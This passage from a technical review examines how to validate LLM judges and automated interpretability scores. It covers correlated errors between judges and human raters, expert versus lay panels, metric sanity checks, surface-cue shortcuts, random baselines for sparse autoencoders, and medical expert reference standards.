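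The judge that labels every patch correctly scores well below the one that repeats the raters' errors. The case for the knowledgeable judge is less clear-cut than the table suggests. It makes 200 errors in total, compared with 150 for the copying judge, because halos are rare and the copying judge raises fewer false alarms. But the knowledgeable judge has higher balanced accuracy, 0.90 compared with 0.83, and misses 20 halos instead of 60.

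Few judges would copy their raters exactly, but a partial overlap in errors can also inflate a judge's score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of true cases, while the reference test detects half of them and never gives a false alarm. If the two tests err independently, the new test's sensitivity is correctly measured as 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

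Errors that a judge shares with the reference raters can also bias a comparison between two judges. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference often had little effect on the measured difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Those conditions would hold if researchers used lay raters as the reference to compare a judge that makes the same errors as lay people with a knowledgeable one.

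Sherwin considers independence a reasonable assumption when two tests work by different mechanisms. That is harder to defend for a judge and a lay rater who look at the same patch, since the same pale gap could fool both. Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models' scores were too high and stronger models' scores were too low.

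Statistical corrections exist for raters with known error rates, but the simplest ones also assume that the errors are independent. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that, without a correction, a judge's measured sensitivity reflects its agreement with the annotator and may differ from its true sensitivity.

### Two reliable panels that disagree

Real rater panels can differ enough to completely change the verdict on a judge. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 automatic systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, score the same summaries, then correlated their scores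 with each panel's average ratings.

The largest model's correlation, averaged over the four qualities, was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Correlation with the experts generally rose with model size, from 0.13 for the smallest model, but no model's average correlation with the crowd exceeded 0.053.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another too well for random clicking to explain this. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The estimated reliability of the panel averages, meaning the correlation expected between the averages of two similar panels, was 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts, depending on the quality rated. The usual correction for noisy raters divides a correlation by the highest value that their reliability allows. That value is about 0.91 for the crowd, so the correction would leave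 0.04 almost unchanged. The experts' average predicted the crowd's average no better than the model did.

To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan divided the summaries into groups and calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same average score, and 1 if scores differ only between groups. Because group averages also differ by chance, Narayanan shuffled the data 2,000 times to see what η² values chance alone would produce.

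| Source of scores | η², grouped by system | η², grouped by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowd | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Largest model | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's scores differed between systems no more than expected by chance, but they differed between articles by much more than that. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, though Narayanan does not identify it. SummEval's main purpose is to compare summarisation systems, and the crowd's ratings were useless for that. A reliability check would not have revealed the problem, because the ratings were consistent.

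The result comes from one dataset, partly because only SummEval, of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, supports the full analysis item by item. DICES also has separate panels that rated the same items, but a single model wrote all of its responses, so there are no systems to compare. The SummEval panels also followed different procedures. The experts had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores, while the crowdworkers had a single anonymous round. Expertise may therefore not be the cause of the gap, and Narayanan warns against reading it as evidence of poor crowd work. The study shows that the panels are not interchangeable, but it does not prove that the experts were right. The correlation was 0.55 with one panel and 0.04 with the other, so any study that reports human agreement should name the panel.

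In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did. But on fluency, both models and the crowd agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. The experts had given 86% of summaries full marks for fluency, while the models usually marked them lower, possibly because the instructions penalised formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case.

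### Do judges resemble experts or lay people?

An older experiment, reported in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), found the opposite pattern. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two language models answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field, as did ten lay people per field. GPT-4, the judge, chose between the same pairs of answers, both with its normal instructions and when told to act as an expert in the field.

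| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge with expert persona and lay people | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. The study's headline figures for experts, 68% and 64%, come from the judge with the persona, while the 80% for lay people comes from the judge without it. The persona raised the judge's agreement with experts by only four points and lowered its agreement with lay people by the same amount. When the same version of the judge is used for both groups, the gap between lay people and experts is 16 to 20 points without the persona and 8 to 12 with it.

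Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments resembled lay people's because developers had trained models mostly on lay people's preferences. In the written reasons, GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted advice that a client could absorb and objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 let pass. If GPT-4 and lay people both prefer detail, that preference could produce much of their 80% agreement without any shared factual errors, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that judges repeat lay mistakes.

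Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the same questions and newer models, but later studies of related tasks mostly find that judges agree more closely with experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 questions about the empathy shown in 200 conversations. The median kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another, while the median between the crowd and the experts was 0.33.

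Greater agreement with experts did not show whose ratings were right. Some questions asked how much a reply would make a person feel understood or cared for, and the people seeking support had rated this themselves. On six of the nine questions with such ratings, the crowd's ratings were closer to the support seekers' than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the support seekers may both have rated generously.

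*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer parallel to Szymanski's study. It examines chatbot replies to people in distress for several behaviours, including endorsement, in which a reply adopts the user's interpretation of events. Across three groups of behaviours, two language-model judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two clinically trained raters, and 0.30 to 0.42 with lay raters. For endorsement, in cases where both trained raters agreed, the lay raters' majority vote had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 86%.

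These error rates are worse than those in the halo example. If such raters supplied the reference for a behaviour present in 20% of replies, a judge that was always correct would appear to have a sensitivity of only 0.52. The 60% estimate is rough because it rests on 30 cases and the trained raters' own kappa for endorsement was only 0.40.

Other studies have compared newer judges with experts alone. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with each other's at 0.57. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts. The remaining disagreements are often about safety. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice, judges agreed with a dietitian and two nutritionists on factual accuracy nearly as much as the three agreed with each other, but rated the answers' safety well above the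 experts' consensus. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that four different judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, so adding judges did not correct the bias.

Two studies found exceptions to the general trend. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians and three recent models compared answers from four AI systems. The models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), most of eight models with assigned personas judged contracts more like lay people than like legal professionals. A judge's resemblance to experts therefore has to be measured for each kind of question.

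### What carries over to interpretability

The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no concept label, including labels for network features. When the raters understand the concept, their errors should distort the judge's score only a little. With a reference sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.99, the knowledgeable judge in the halo example would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.90. Human raters checking features of ordinary web text are probably about as accurate as this reference, although researchers seldom measure their raters' error rates.

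The evidence from human panels is less direct. It shows that panels can each be reliable yet measure different things, and that lay raters can miss much of what trained raters see. None of these studies compared lay people and experts on explanations of network features, so it is an inference that graduate students checking a pathology feature would behave like the lay people who rated emotional support. They might do worse, because recognising a perinuclear halo takes training that reading a chatbot's reply does not.

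Agreement among raters who lack the relevant knowledge would not rule out a shared mistake, and a judge that knows no pathology might make the same mistake and score well. If judges of specialist features improve as the summary judges did, scores based on lay ratings will increasingly understate how good the best judges are, but nobody has shown this yet.

Researchers could adapt Narayanan's variance analysis to their existing data. Suppose lay raters score explanations from three methods for the same 100 features. If the scores vary between features but not between methods, either the methods are equally good or the raters can't tell them apart. Either way, the ratings can't show whether a judge ranks the methods correctly. If the scores do differ between methods, researchers would still need to check them against the judgments of people who know the concept, because a misconception shared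 by the raters can also produce a difference.

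## Can the network's own activations replace human raters?

Only in part. Activations settle whether a feature fired, but the judge still has to recognise the concept that an explanation names.

### Predicting when a feature fires

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all check a judge's predictions against measured activations, ideally on inputs that weren't used to write the explanation. These measurements are easy to collect and exist for every feature, including those that nobody has a word for.

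That coverage matters most in specialist fields. *InterPLM* (2024) labelled fewer than 20% of the features in a protein model with concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe features from 40 example proteins and their Swiss-Prot information, then used the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation with the measured activations was 0.72. But the predictions also drew on Swiss-Prot metadata, so some of the expertise came from the people who annotated the database, and the judge did not have to recognise every motif from sequence alone.

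### The other half of the comparison

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that nearly all existing scores for explanations have the same form. For each input i, let a_i be the feature's activation and c_i the concept label. The score is a function of the two lists:

score = s(a, c)

The network determines a. Depending on the study, c comes from a labelled dataset, human raters, the prompts used to generate the inputs, or a language model. In simulation scoring, c is the judge's predicted activations. A judge that cannot recognise the concept therefore introduces errors into c, and exact values in a do not remove them.

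The choice of s can also hide a bad explanation. Many human evaluations show raters only the inputs on which a neuron fired most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. If a and c contain only ones and zeros, this measures

recall = Σ a_i·c_i / Σ a_i

which is the share of the neuron's activations that the explanation would have predicted. Inputs on which the neuron was silent do not enter the formula, so an explanation loses nothing by being too broad. For the halo feature, "stained tissue" would score 100%.

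Precision divides by Σ c_i instead and has the opposite bias. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on three pictures of dogs and cats and three of other animals. "Animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, though both are wrong. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one is true. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU.

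They turned this idea into two sanity checks, which start from correct concept labels. The missing labels test randomly deletes about half of the positive labels to simulate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test about doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to simulate an explanation that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, its score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The table gives the results for real neurons in vision and language models.

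| Metric | Neurons whose score fell, missing labels | Neurons whose score fell, extra labels | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Yes |
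| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |

Of the 18 metrics tested, only cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed. OpenAI's original simulation scores used top-and-random sampling, which mixes the strongest activations with random inputs and makes correlation behave more like recall.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 patches, and an explanation covers those 100 plus another 100 where the feature doesn't fire. The IoU is only 0.5, but the balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A detection test with 50 randomly chosen non-activating patches would miss all of the extra 100 about 95% of the time, so the explanation would usually get a perfect score.

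These checks evaluate metrics, and Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. However, a poor judge can produce the same kind of labels as the missing labels test. If a judge overlooks half of the halos at random, a correct explanation gets such labels, and no metric could tell them apart from the labels for an explanation that really is too narrow.

Automated interpretability scores appear to err in both directions, even for ordinary text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features fire on newly generated passages intended to activate them. Eight features scored above 0.9 but never fired on the new passages, although the way the passages began may explain this for three of them. Other features had low scores but fired reliably on the new passages, and most of a random sample of these looked interpretable on inspection.

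### High scores from surface cues

A judge can also score well without using the explanation if the test items reveal the answer. Chen's rule for counting marked tokens beat the language-model judges, and Chen found a similar problem with position. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for one GPT-2 SAE are 17 tokens long, and the feature fires most strongly on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating excerpts. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. A small model trained on such excerpts without explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with explanations.

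A simple control is to give the judge a shuffled explanation, taken from a different feature. Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, so that the middle token was no longer special, and gave a commercial model called Jev either the real explanation or a shuffled one. Jev's outputs correlated with the activations at 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than most judges, scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were using the explanations.

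Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the judge, given the real explanation, beats every simple rule that ignores explanations, and fails to do so when given a shuffled one. The presence of a cue doesn't prove that a judge exploited it. When Chen removed the cues from the marks, the Llama 70B judge's score barely changed.

The scores also depend on which excerpts a researcher draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 features from each of two models. They measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For detection, the most stable method overall, the correlation was only 0.18 and 0.07 for the two models when they redrew the activating excerpts, but 0.82 and 0.93 when they reworded the explanations. Average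 scores changed much less, consistent with the tiny variation Chanin found between repeated SAEBench runs. An average over many features may therefore be repeatable even when a single feature's score depends mostly on which excerpts were drawn.

### Separating the explanation from the judge

A researcher can't tell from one low score whether the explanation or the judge is the problem. Having several judges each score the same set of explanations, on the same test items, can separate the two possibilities.

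Suppose the test contains 100 patches with perinuclear halos, 100 with other pale gaps beside a nucleus, and 100 with neither. A pathologist labels 90 of the halos and 10 of the other gaps as halos. A lay judge, human or language model, labels all 200 pale gaps as halos. Both identify pale gaps perfectly when asked to. The table shows the balanced accuracy each judge would give three explanations, depending on what the feature actually responds to.

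| Explanation | Fires on halos only: pathologist | Fires on halos only: lay judge | Fires on any pale gap: pathologist | Fires on any pale gap: lay judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perinuclear halo" | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "Pale gap beside a nucleus" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled, from an unrelated feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pathologist's scores favour the correct explanation in both cases. The lay judge always gives "perinuclear halo" and "pale gap" the same score because it treats them as synonyms. When the feature fires on any pale gap, the lay judge gives the wrong explanation, "perinuclear halo", a perfect score, and the pathologist does not. If an explanation's score falls when the judge knows more, the explanation may be wrong.

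The shuffled explanations would score above 0.50 if the patches contained surface cues. But the lay judge passes this control while endorsing the wrong explanation, so shuffling can't replace a judge who knows the concept. Some of the shuffled explanations should also come from similar features, because a judge could reject an explanation about bone just by noticing that the patch shows cervical tissue.

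Without the 100 patches with other pale gaps, both explanations would fit the activations equally well. Random sampling may find few such patches, so someone has to know which lookalikes to search for.

Researchers could also vary a single model's knowledge by giving it expert annotations for the test items in one condition and withholding them in the other. This would keep the judge's general ability the same, unlike a comparison between a pathologist and a language model. Either way, the researcher has to know in advance which judge understands the concept. If none of them does, all their results will look like the lay judge's.

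### Scoring features without explanations

Another way to separate the two is to leave out the explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a judge five short excerpts, four that activated a latent and one "intruder" that did not, and ask it to find the intruder. The activations determine the correct answer, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose highlight roughly as many tokens in the intruder as in the other excerpts, which should prevent a judge from succeeding by counting highlighted tokens.

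Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents and were right 64% of the time. Across latents, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with the human results was 0.52. People and stronger models could find many of the intruders, so a low score from the small model is weak evidence about a latent. Researchers could therefore use the task to screen judges. If a judge finds the intruders but predicts activations badly from the explanation, either the explanation is wrong or the judge doesn't know what the words in it mean.

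The method helps with specialist features because the judge can learn what to look for from the four activating examples. An untrained person might notice that four patches share a clear ring around the nucleus without knowing that pathologists call it a halo. But success would not show that "perinuclear halo" is the right name, or that the ring isn't an artefact of slide preparation.

Paulo and Belrose still regard human evaluation as the gold standard. They call a latent interpretable if a human can distinguish activating from non-activating examples, and they were pleased that the model rarely outperformed them, since this suggests that it was not finding patterns people cannot see. This view is reasonable for everyday text, but whether a tissue feature counted as interpretable would depend on which human took the test.

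### What random baselines say about judges

Several studies have tested whether automated scores can distinguish features a network learned from features that come from random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, especially for larger models, the two sets of SAEs had similar fuzzing scores.

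The judge's scores for the random networks may have been correct. These networks' latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens, and an explanation such as "the word *bone*" predicts latents like these well. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance. The scores reflected whether an explanation predicted a latent's activity, but they did not show whether the network had learned anything complex.

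*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In its closest match to normal training, each latent's decoder direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where it started. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of each latent, and a separate GPT-4o mini used the explanation to classify 50 activating and 50 random texts. For one type of SAE, the average accuracy was 0.88 with this restriction and 0.90 with normal training.

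These latents were not entirely random, because the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, could still learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the judge's scores did fall when the firing patterns themselves were random. They present the results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs fail. Part of the similarity could also come from the metric, because accuracy on an evenly split test equals balanced accuracy, which often misses explanations that are too broad.

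Both studies show that a correct judge can give a high score to a feature of little scientific interest, but neither shows that judges misread explanations. A researcher who wants to claim that a network learned a concept therefore also needs a random baseline. *RumiFold* (2026) uses one when labelling the features of a protein model. A feature gets a label from Swiss-Prot only if it predicts the annotation on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. In the main model, 13.7% of features qualified, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

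### Two medical studies

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the numerical representations that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents, and asked medical experts to predict activations directly. MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model from Google, described each neuron and then estimated the probability that it would fire on new texts. For their main model, the average correlation with the correct answers was 0.440. MedGemma did just as well (0.439) when given a plain list of each neuron's most distinctive words instead of the description. Two other small models' predictions also correlated positively with the activations.

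Five medical experts then read descriptions of 30 neurons, each with one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the neuron would fire. Their average rating correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. All three errors were missed activations. Most studies of specialist features lack this kind of evidence, in which the readers know the subject and the correct answers do not depend on anyone's opinion.

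The sample was small and favourable. With 30 passages, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. Bouchacourt and Brison also drew the neurons from the 60 with the highest automated scores, which would be the top 2.5% of the 2,379 scored neurons in their main model. The result suggests that the highest scores usually reflect descriptions that experts can use. It cannot show how often MedGemma gives a low score to a good description, because the experts saw no low-scoring neurons. The experts' 0.81 also cannot be compared with MedGemma's 0.440, which is an average over all the scored neurons.

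One example shows how medical knowledge could lead to a wrong prediction. A passage recommended blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, but never used the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The neurons that MedGemma had labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" did not fire on it. A doctor would probably say, correctly, that the passage describes both concepts, and would predict that the neurons fire. That prediction would be wrong because the labels are broader than what the neurons detect.

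Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, relied much more heavily on one model, using MedGemma 27B both to describe features and to test the descriptions. They trained SAEs on two image networks, using more than 900,000 CT and MRI images. MedGemma 27B described each feature from five images that strongly activated it and information such as the body part and type of scan. In a separate call, it saw the same images and chose the best of five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It chose the right one for 83 of 100 features from one network and 70 of 100 from the other, while chance would give 20.

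Wesp and colleagues argue that separate calls with different prompts prevent the model from simply recognising its own work, but the model can still make the same error in both calls. If MedGemma mistakes one structure for another when it writes a description, it may well make the same mistake when it processes the same images again, and it will then favour the incorrect description.

The activations also play a smaller part than in the retrieval study. They determine which images the judge sees, but the judge does not predict activations on new images or see any images where the feature was inactive. An overly broad description could still be chosen if it fitted the images better than the four alternatives, which came from randomly chosen features and might concern a different organ or type of scan. The 100 features were the ones whose top images had the most consistent anatomy, and the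 researchers left their random-weight network out of this test. The scores show that the descriptions distinguish these features from one another. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

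## Can experts supply the reference standard?

Experts recognise concepts that lay raters miss, so they are the obvious source of concept labels for specialist features. But their answers depend on how researchers collect them, and an expert on tissue or proteins may know nothing about the network under study. Medical researchers have long collected expert answers, because they often have to evaluate a new test for a disease that no existing test can diagnose with certainty.

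### Expert panels in medicine

In a study of a new test for heart failure, several doctors may read each patient's records and agree on who has the disease. The researchers then use the panel's diagnoses as the reference standard for the test. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviews 81 studies that used such panels, most often for psychiatric, heart and lung conditions.

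Most panels were small. Of the 63 studies that gave a number, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. The largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues think these numbers are low, since researchers only need a panel when the diagnosis is difficult. In 37 of 61 studies, the panel covered more than one field of expertise.

The experts usually worked from written summaries of each patient's history and test results. They also saw original material, such as X-ray images, in only nine studies. A summary often includes somebody else's interpretation, so a panel that has to decide whether a patch contains a perinuclear halo should look at the patch itself.

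In 51 studies the panel decided together, and in 17 the researchers combined the members' separate judgments. Members who meet can correct one another's oversights, but they can also persuade one another of a wrong diagnosis. In some panels, each member first made a diagnosis alone, and the group then discussed the cases on which members disagreed. This saves time and preserves the independent answers, which researchers need to calculate how well the experts agree. When members still disagreed, the panel voted, consulted another expert or asked for more information. Nobody has established whether meetings produce better diagnoses than separate judgments.

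Of the 81 studies, 67 left out details that a reader would need to repeat the procedure. Only 29 explained how the panel handled disagreements, and 17 reported agreement as a kappa or a percentage. Many called the panel members experts without giving their profession or years of experience. Readers often couldn't tell whether "consensus diagnosis" meant that the members had discussed each case or only that there had been a panel.

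Panels are also slower and more subjective than a fixed rule for combining test results, or than latent class analysis, which estimates the truth statistically from several imperfect tests. But experts on a panel can interpret each result in light of the others, as they would in a clinic.

### Why the panel should not see the judge's answers

Diagnostic researchers call the test under evaluation the index test. If panel members see its result, they may give it too much weight, and the test then helps produce the diagnoses it is checked against. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) warns that this problem, called incorporation bias, can inflate estimates of accuracy, and advises researchers to hide the index test's result from the panel. Of the 53 studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues that described what the panel could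 see, only 23 withheld the index test's result, while 21 gave the panel everything.

When researchers validate an interpretability judge, the judge is the index test. Suppose a panel of pathologists labels 200 patches for perinuclear halos, with the same counts as the single pathologist in the first section's example, and disagrees with the judge on 26 patches. If the panel had seen the judge's answers first and adopted them on half of those 26, it would have disagreed with the judge on only 13.

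| | Panel decides alone | Panel sees the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Halo according to both | 12 | 21 |
| Halo according to the judge only | 18 | 9 |
| Halo according to the panel only | 8 | 4 |
| No halo according to either | 162 | 166 |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's apparent specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.73 |

The judge gave the same answers in both cases. A researcher who reported the right-hand column would describe a mediocre judge as a good one.

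Hiding the index test's result from the panel also withholds information that might have corrected some of the panel's errors. If the judge had spotted halos that the pathologists overlooked, some of the changes in the table would be improvements. To address this, two studies in the review used staged unblinding, in which the panel made a diagnosis without the index test's result, then saw the result and made a second one. The same procedure would suit interpretability. The pathologists' initial labels would serve as the reference, and their later changes would show which patches to re-examine.

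Researchers should also hide the activations from the experts. A pathologist who knows that the "halo" feature fired strongly on a patch has a reason to find a halo there, so the concept label would no longer be independent of the network.

### A panel of psychologists

Expert panels are still rare in interpretability, but Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used one on a fairly large scale in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*. They looked for SAE features that control how strongly a language model's writing displays each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). For each candidate feature, they pushed the model's internal activations both ways along the feature's direction, by varying amounts, and collected the model's answers to questions such as how it would behave at a social gathering. A valid feature should move the answers steadily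 from one end of the trait to the other.

Three psychologists each gave 723 candidate features a yes-or-no verdict alone, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judged the same candidates independently. The psychologists accepted 138 features and the model accepted 286, with 103 in common.

| | Panel accepted | Panel rejected | Total |
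|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the model accepted 103 of the 138 features that the experts accepted, a sensitivity of 75%. The model accepted 286 features in total, about twice as many as the experts, despite instructions to reject a feature when unsure. The experts accepted only 103 of those 286, so the model's precision was 36%.

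The model and the panel agreed on 505 of 723 candidates, or 70%. A judge that rejected every candidate would have agreed with the panel 81% of the time. Kappa between the model and the panel was 0.31, while the psychologists' average Fleiss' kappa before their discussion was 0.74 (Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a consensus and the second measures agreement between individuals, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

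The model could still save the experts some work. The panel had accepted only 8% of the features the model rejected, compared with 19% of all candidates. Psychologists who reviewed only the features the model accepted would read 286 cases instead of 723, but would miss a quarter of the valid features. These numbers are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the model is a useful assistant and that experts remain necessary for precision.

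In their final workflow, a psychologist audits the model's labels, and a panel of three settles uncertain cases. This is sensible for choosing features but would be a poor way to validate the model, because the psychologist starts from the model's answers, which would introduce incorporation bias. The 723 independent verdicts are much better evidence about the judge.

The psychologists had an easier task than a panel that evaluates explanations. They judged whether ordinary text became, for example, more or less extraverted, which is within their expertise. They did not have to say what made the feature fire.

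### Comparing explanations with written descriptions

Convening an expert panel for every new set of explanations is expensive, but much of what experts know is already in textbooks and classification guidelines. Researchers can compile that knowledge into a reference text once and have a language model compare each explanation with it. The judge then only has to match phrases that describe the same thing, without having to recognise a halo in an image.

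*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, MorphoRecoveryBench. It covers explanations of networks that classify whole tissue slides, for instance by telling one type of lung cancer from another. The explanations describe the tissue patterns that push a network towards a given class. The benchmark has seven classification tasks in six organs, and 11 classes with a reference description.

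To write each description, the researchers first gathered the known features of the class from the literature, preferring the World Health Organization's guidelines where these were clear. A board-certified pathologist then removed the generic or ambiguous features and condensed the rest into one to three sentences. The reference for oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour, includes round nuclei and clear cytoplasm, which together give a "fried-egg" appearance. One method's explanation of that class mentioned clear cytoplasm and perinuclear halos, terms that describe much the same appearance.

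The judge, GPT-5.2, splits an explanation into separate claims and marks each as correct or incorrect against the reference. It also lists the features in the reference and marks each as matched or missing. Precision is the share of claims that are correct, recall is the share of reference features that the explanation matched, and the final score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

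For example, an explanation of lobular breast cancer with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.67 has an F1 of 0.63. The researchers' own method, SCOPE, had an average F1 of 0.50 over the 11 classes, compared with 0.09 for explanations generated from randomly chosen concepts.

To check the judge, a pathologist graded 47 explanations by the same procedure. The pathologist's F1 scores and the judge's had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, which is high, but the explanations came from four methods of very different quality. The weakest method averaged 0.07 according to the pathologist and 0.05 according to the judge, while SCOPE averaged 0.44 and 0.52. A judge that could only tell terrible explanations from reasonable ones would therefore also correlate fairly well with the pathologist. SCOPE led the next-best method by 0.28 in the judge's scores and by 0.18 in the pathologist's, so the judge ranked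 the two correctly but exaggerated the difference.

The correlation also depends on the reference descriptions, because the pathologist and the judge both compared the explanations with them. Their agreement shows that the judge matches texts much as a pathologist does, but it cannot reveal errors or omissions in the descriptions.

The judge's instructions allow a well-known clinical association to count as a match, so "high nuclear-cytoplasmic ratio" matches "high histologic grade". This avoids penalising explanations for their wording, but it can also reward vague ones. For basal-like breast cancer, random concepts scored 0.23 on average, probably because the reference lists many features that are common in aggressive tumours. A score of 0.3 would therefore mean little for that class, but more for lobular breast cancer, where random concepts scored 0.02.

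### Criteria that experts approve

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. It scores the reasons a language model gives for its own predictions, such as why a patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reference is a list of the criteria an expert would consider.

OpenAI's o3 model drafted each list of criteria from a literature search. One expert per task then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and checked that colleagues would accept the result. GPT-4o splits an explanation into claims, discards those that are unsupported or irrelevant and compares the rest with the list. A claim scores 1 for fully matching a criterion, 0.5 for partly matching one and 0 for matching none. The explanation's score is the average across all its claims, with discarded claims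 counted as 0.

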